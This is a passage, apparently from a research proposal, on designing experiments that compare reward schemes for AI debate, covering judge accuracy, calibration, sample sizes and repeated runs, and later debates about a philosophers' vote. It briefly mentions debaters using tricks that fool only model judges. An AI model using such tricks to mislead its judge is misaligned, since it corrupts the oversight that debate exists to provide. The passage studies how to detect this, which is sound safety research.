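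The experimenters would mainly measure the judge's accuracy and log score on new questions, and the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. If one reward led to 77% accuracy and another to 81%, they would need about 1,600 questions per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions for every reward would reduce this number. They would also have to repeat each training run several times, because results varied a lot between runs in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

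Repeating the test with a judge that underreacts to evidence would show which rewards are harmed most by poor updating. Having people judge some of the final debates could also expose tricks that work only on models.

The experimenters could then move towards moral questions by having the AIs debate how a panel of philosophers voted on a dilemma, with the result hidden from the judge. The debaters would have to discuss moral reasons, and the experimenters could check the judge's credences against the vote. This would show which reward best informs the judge about what the philosophers think, but not whether the philosophers are right.
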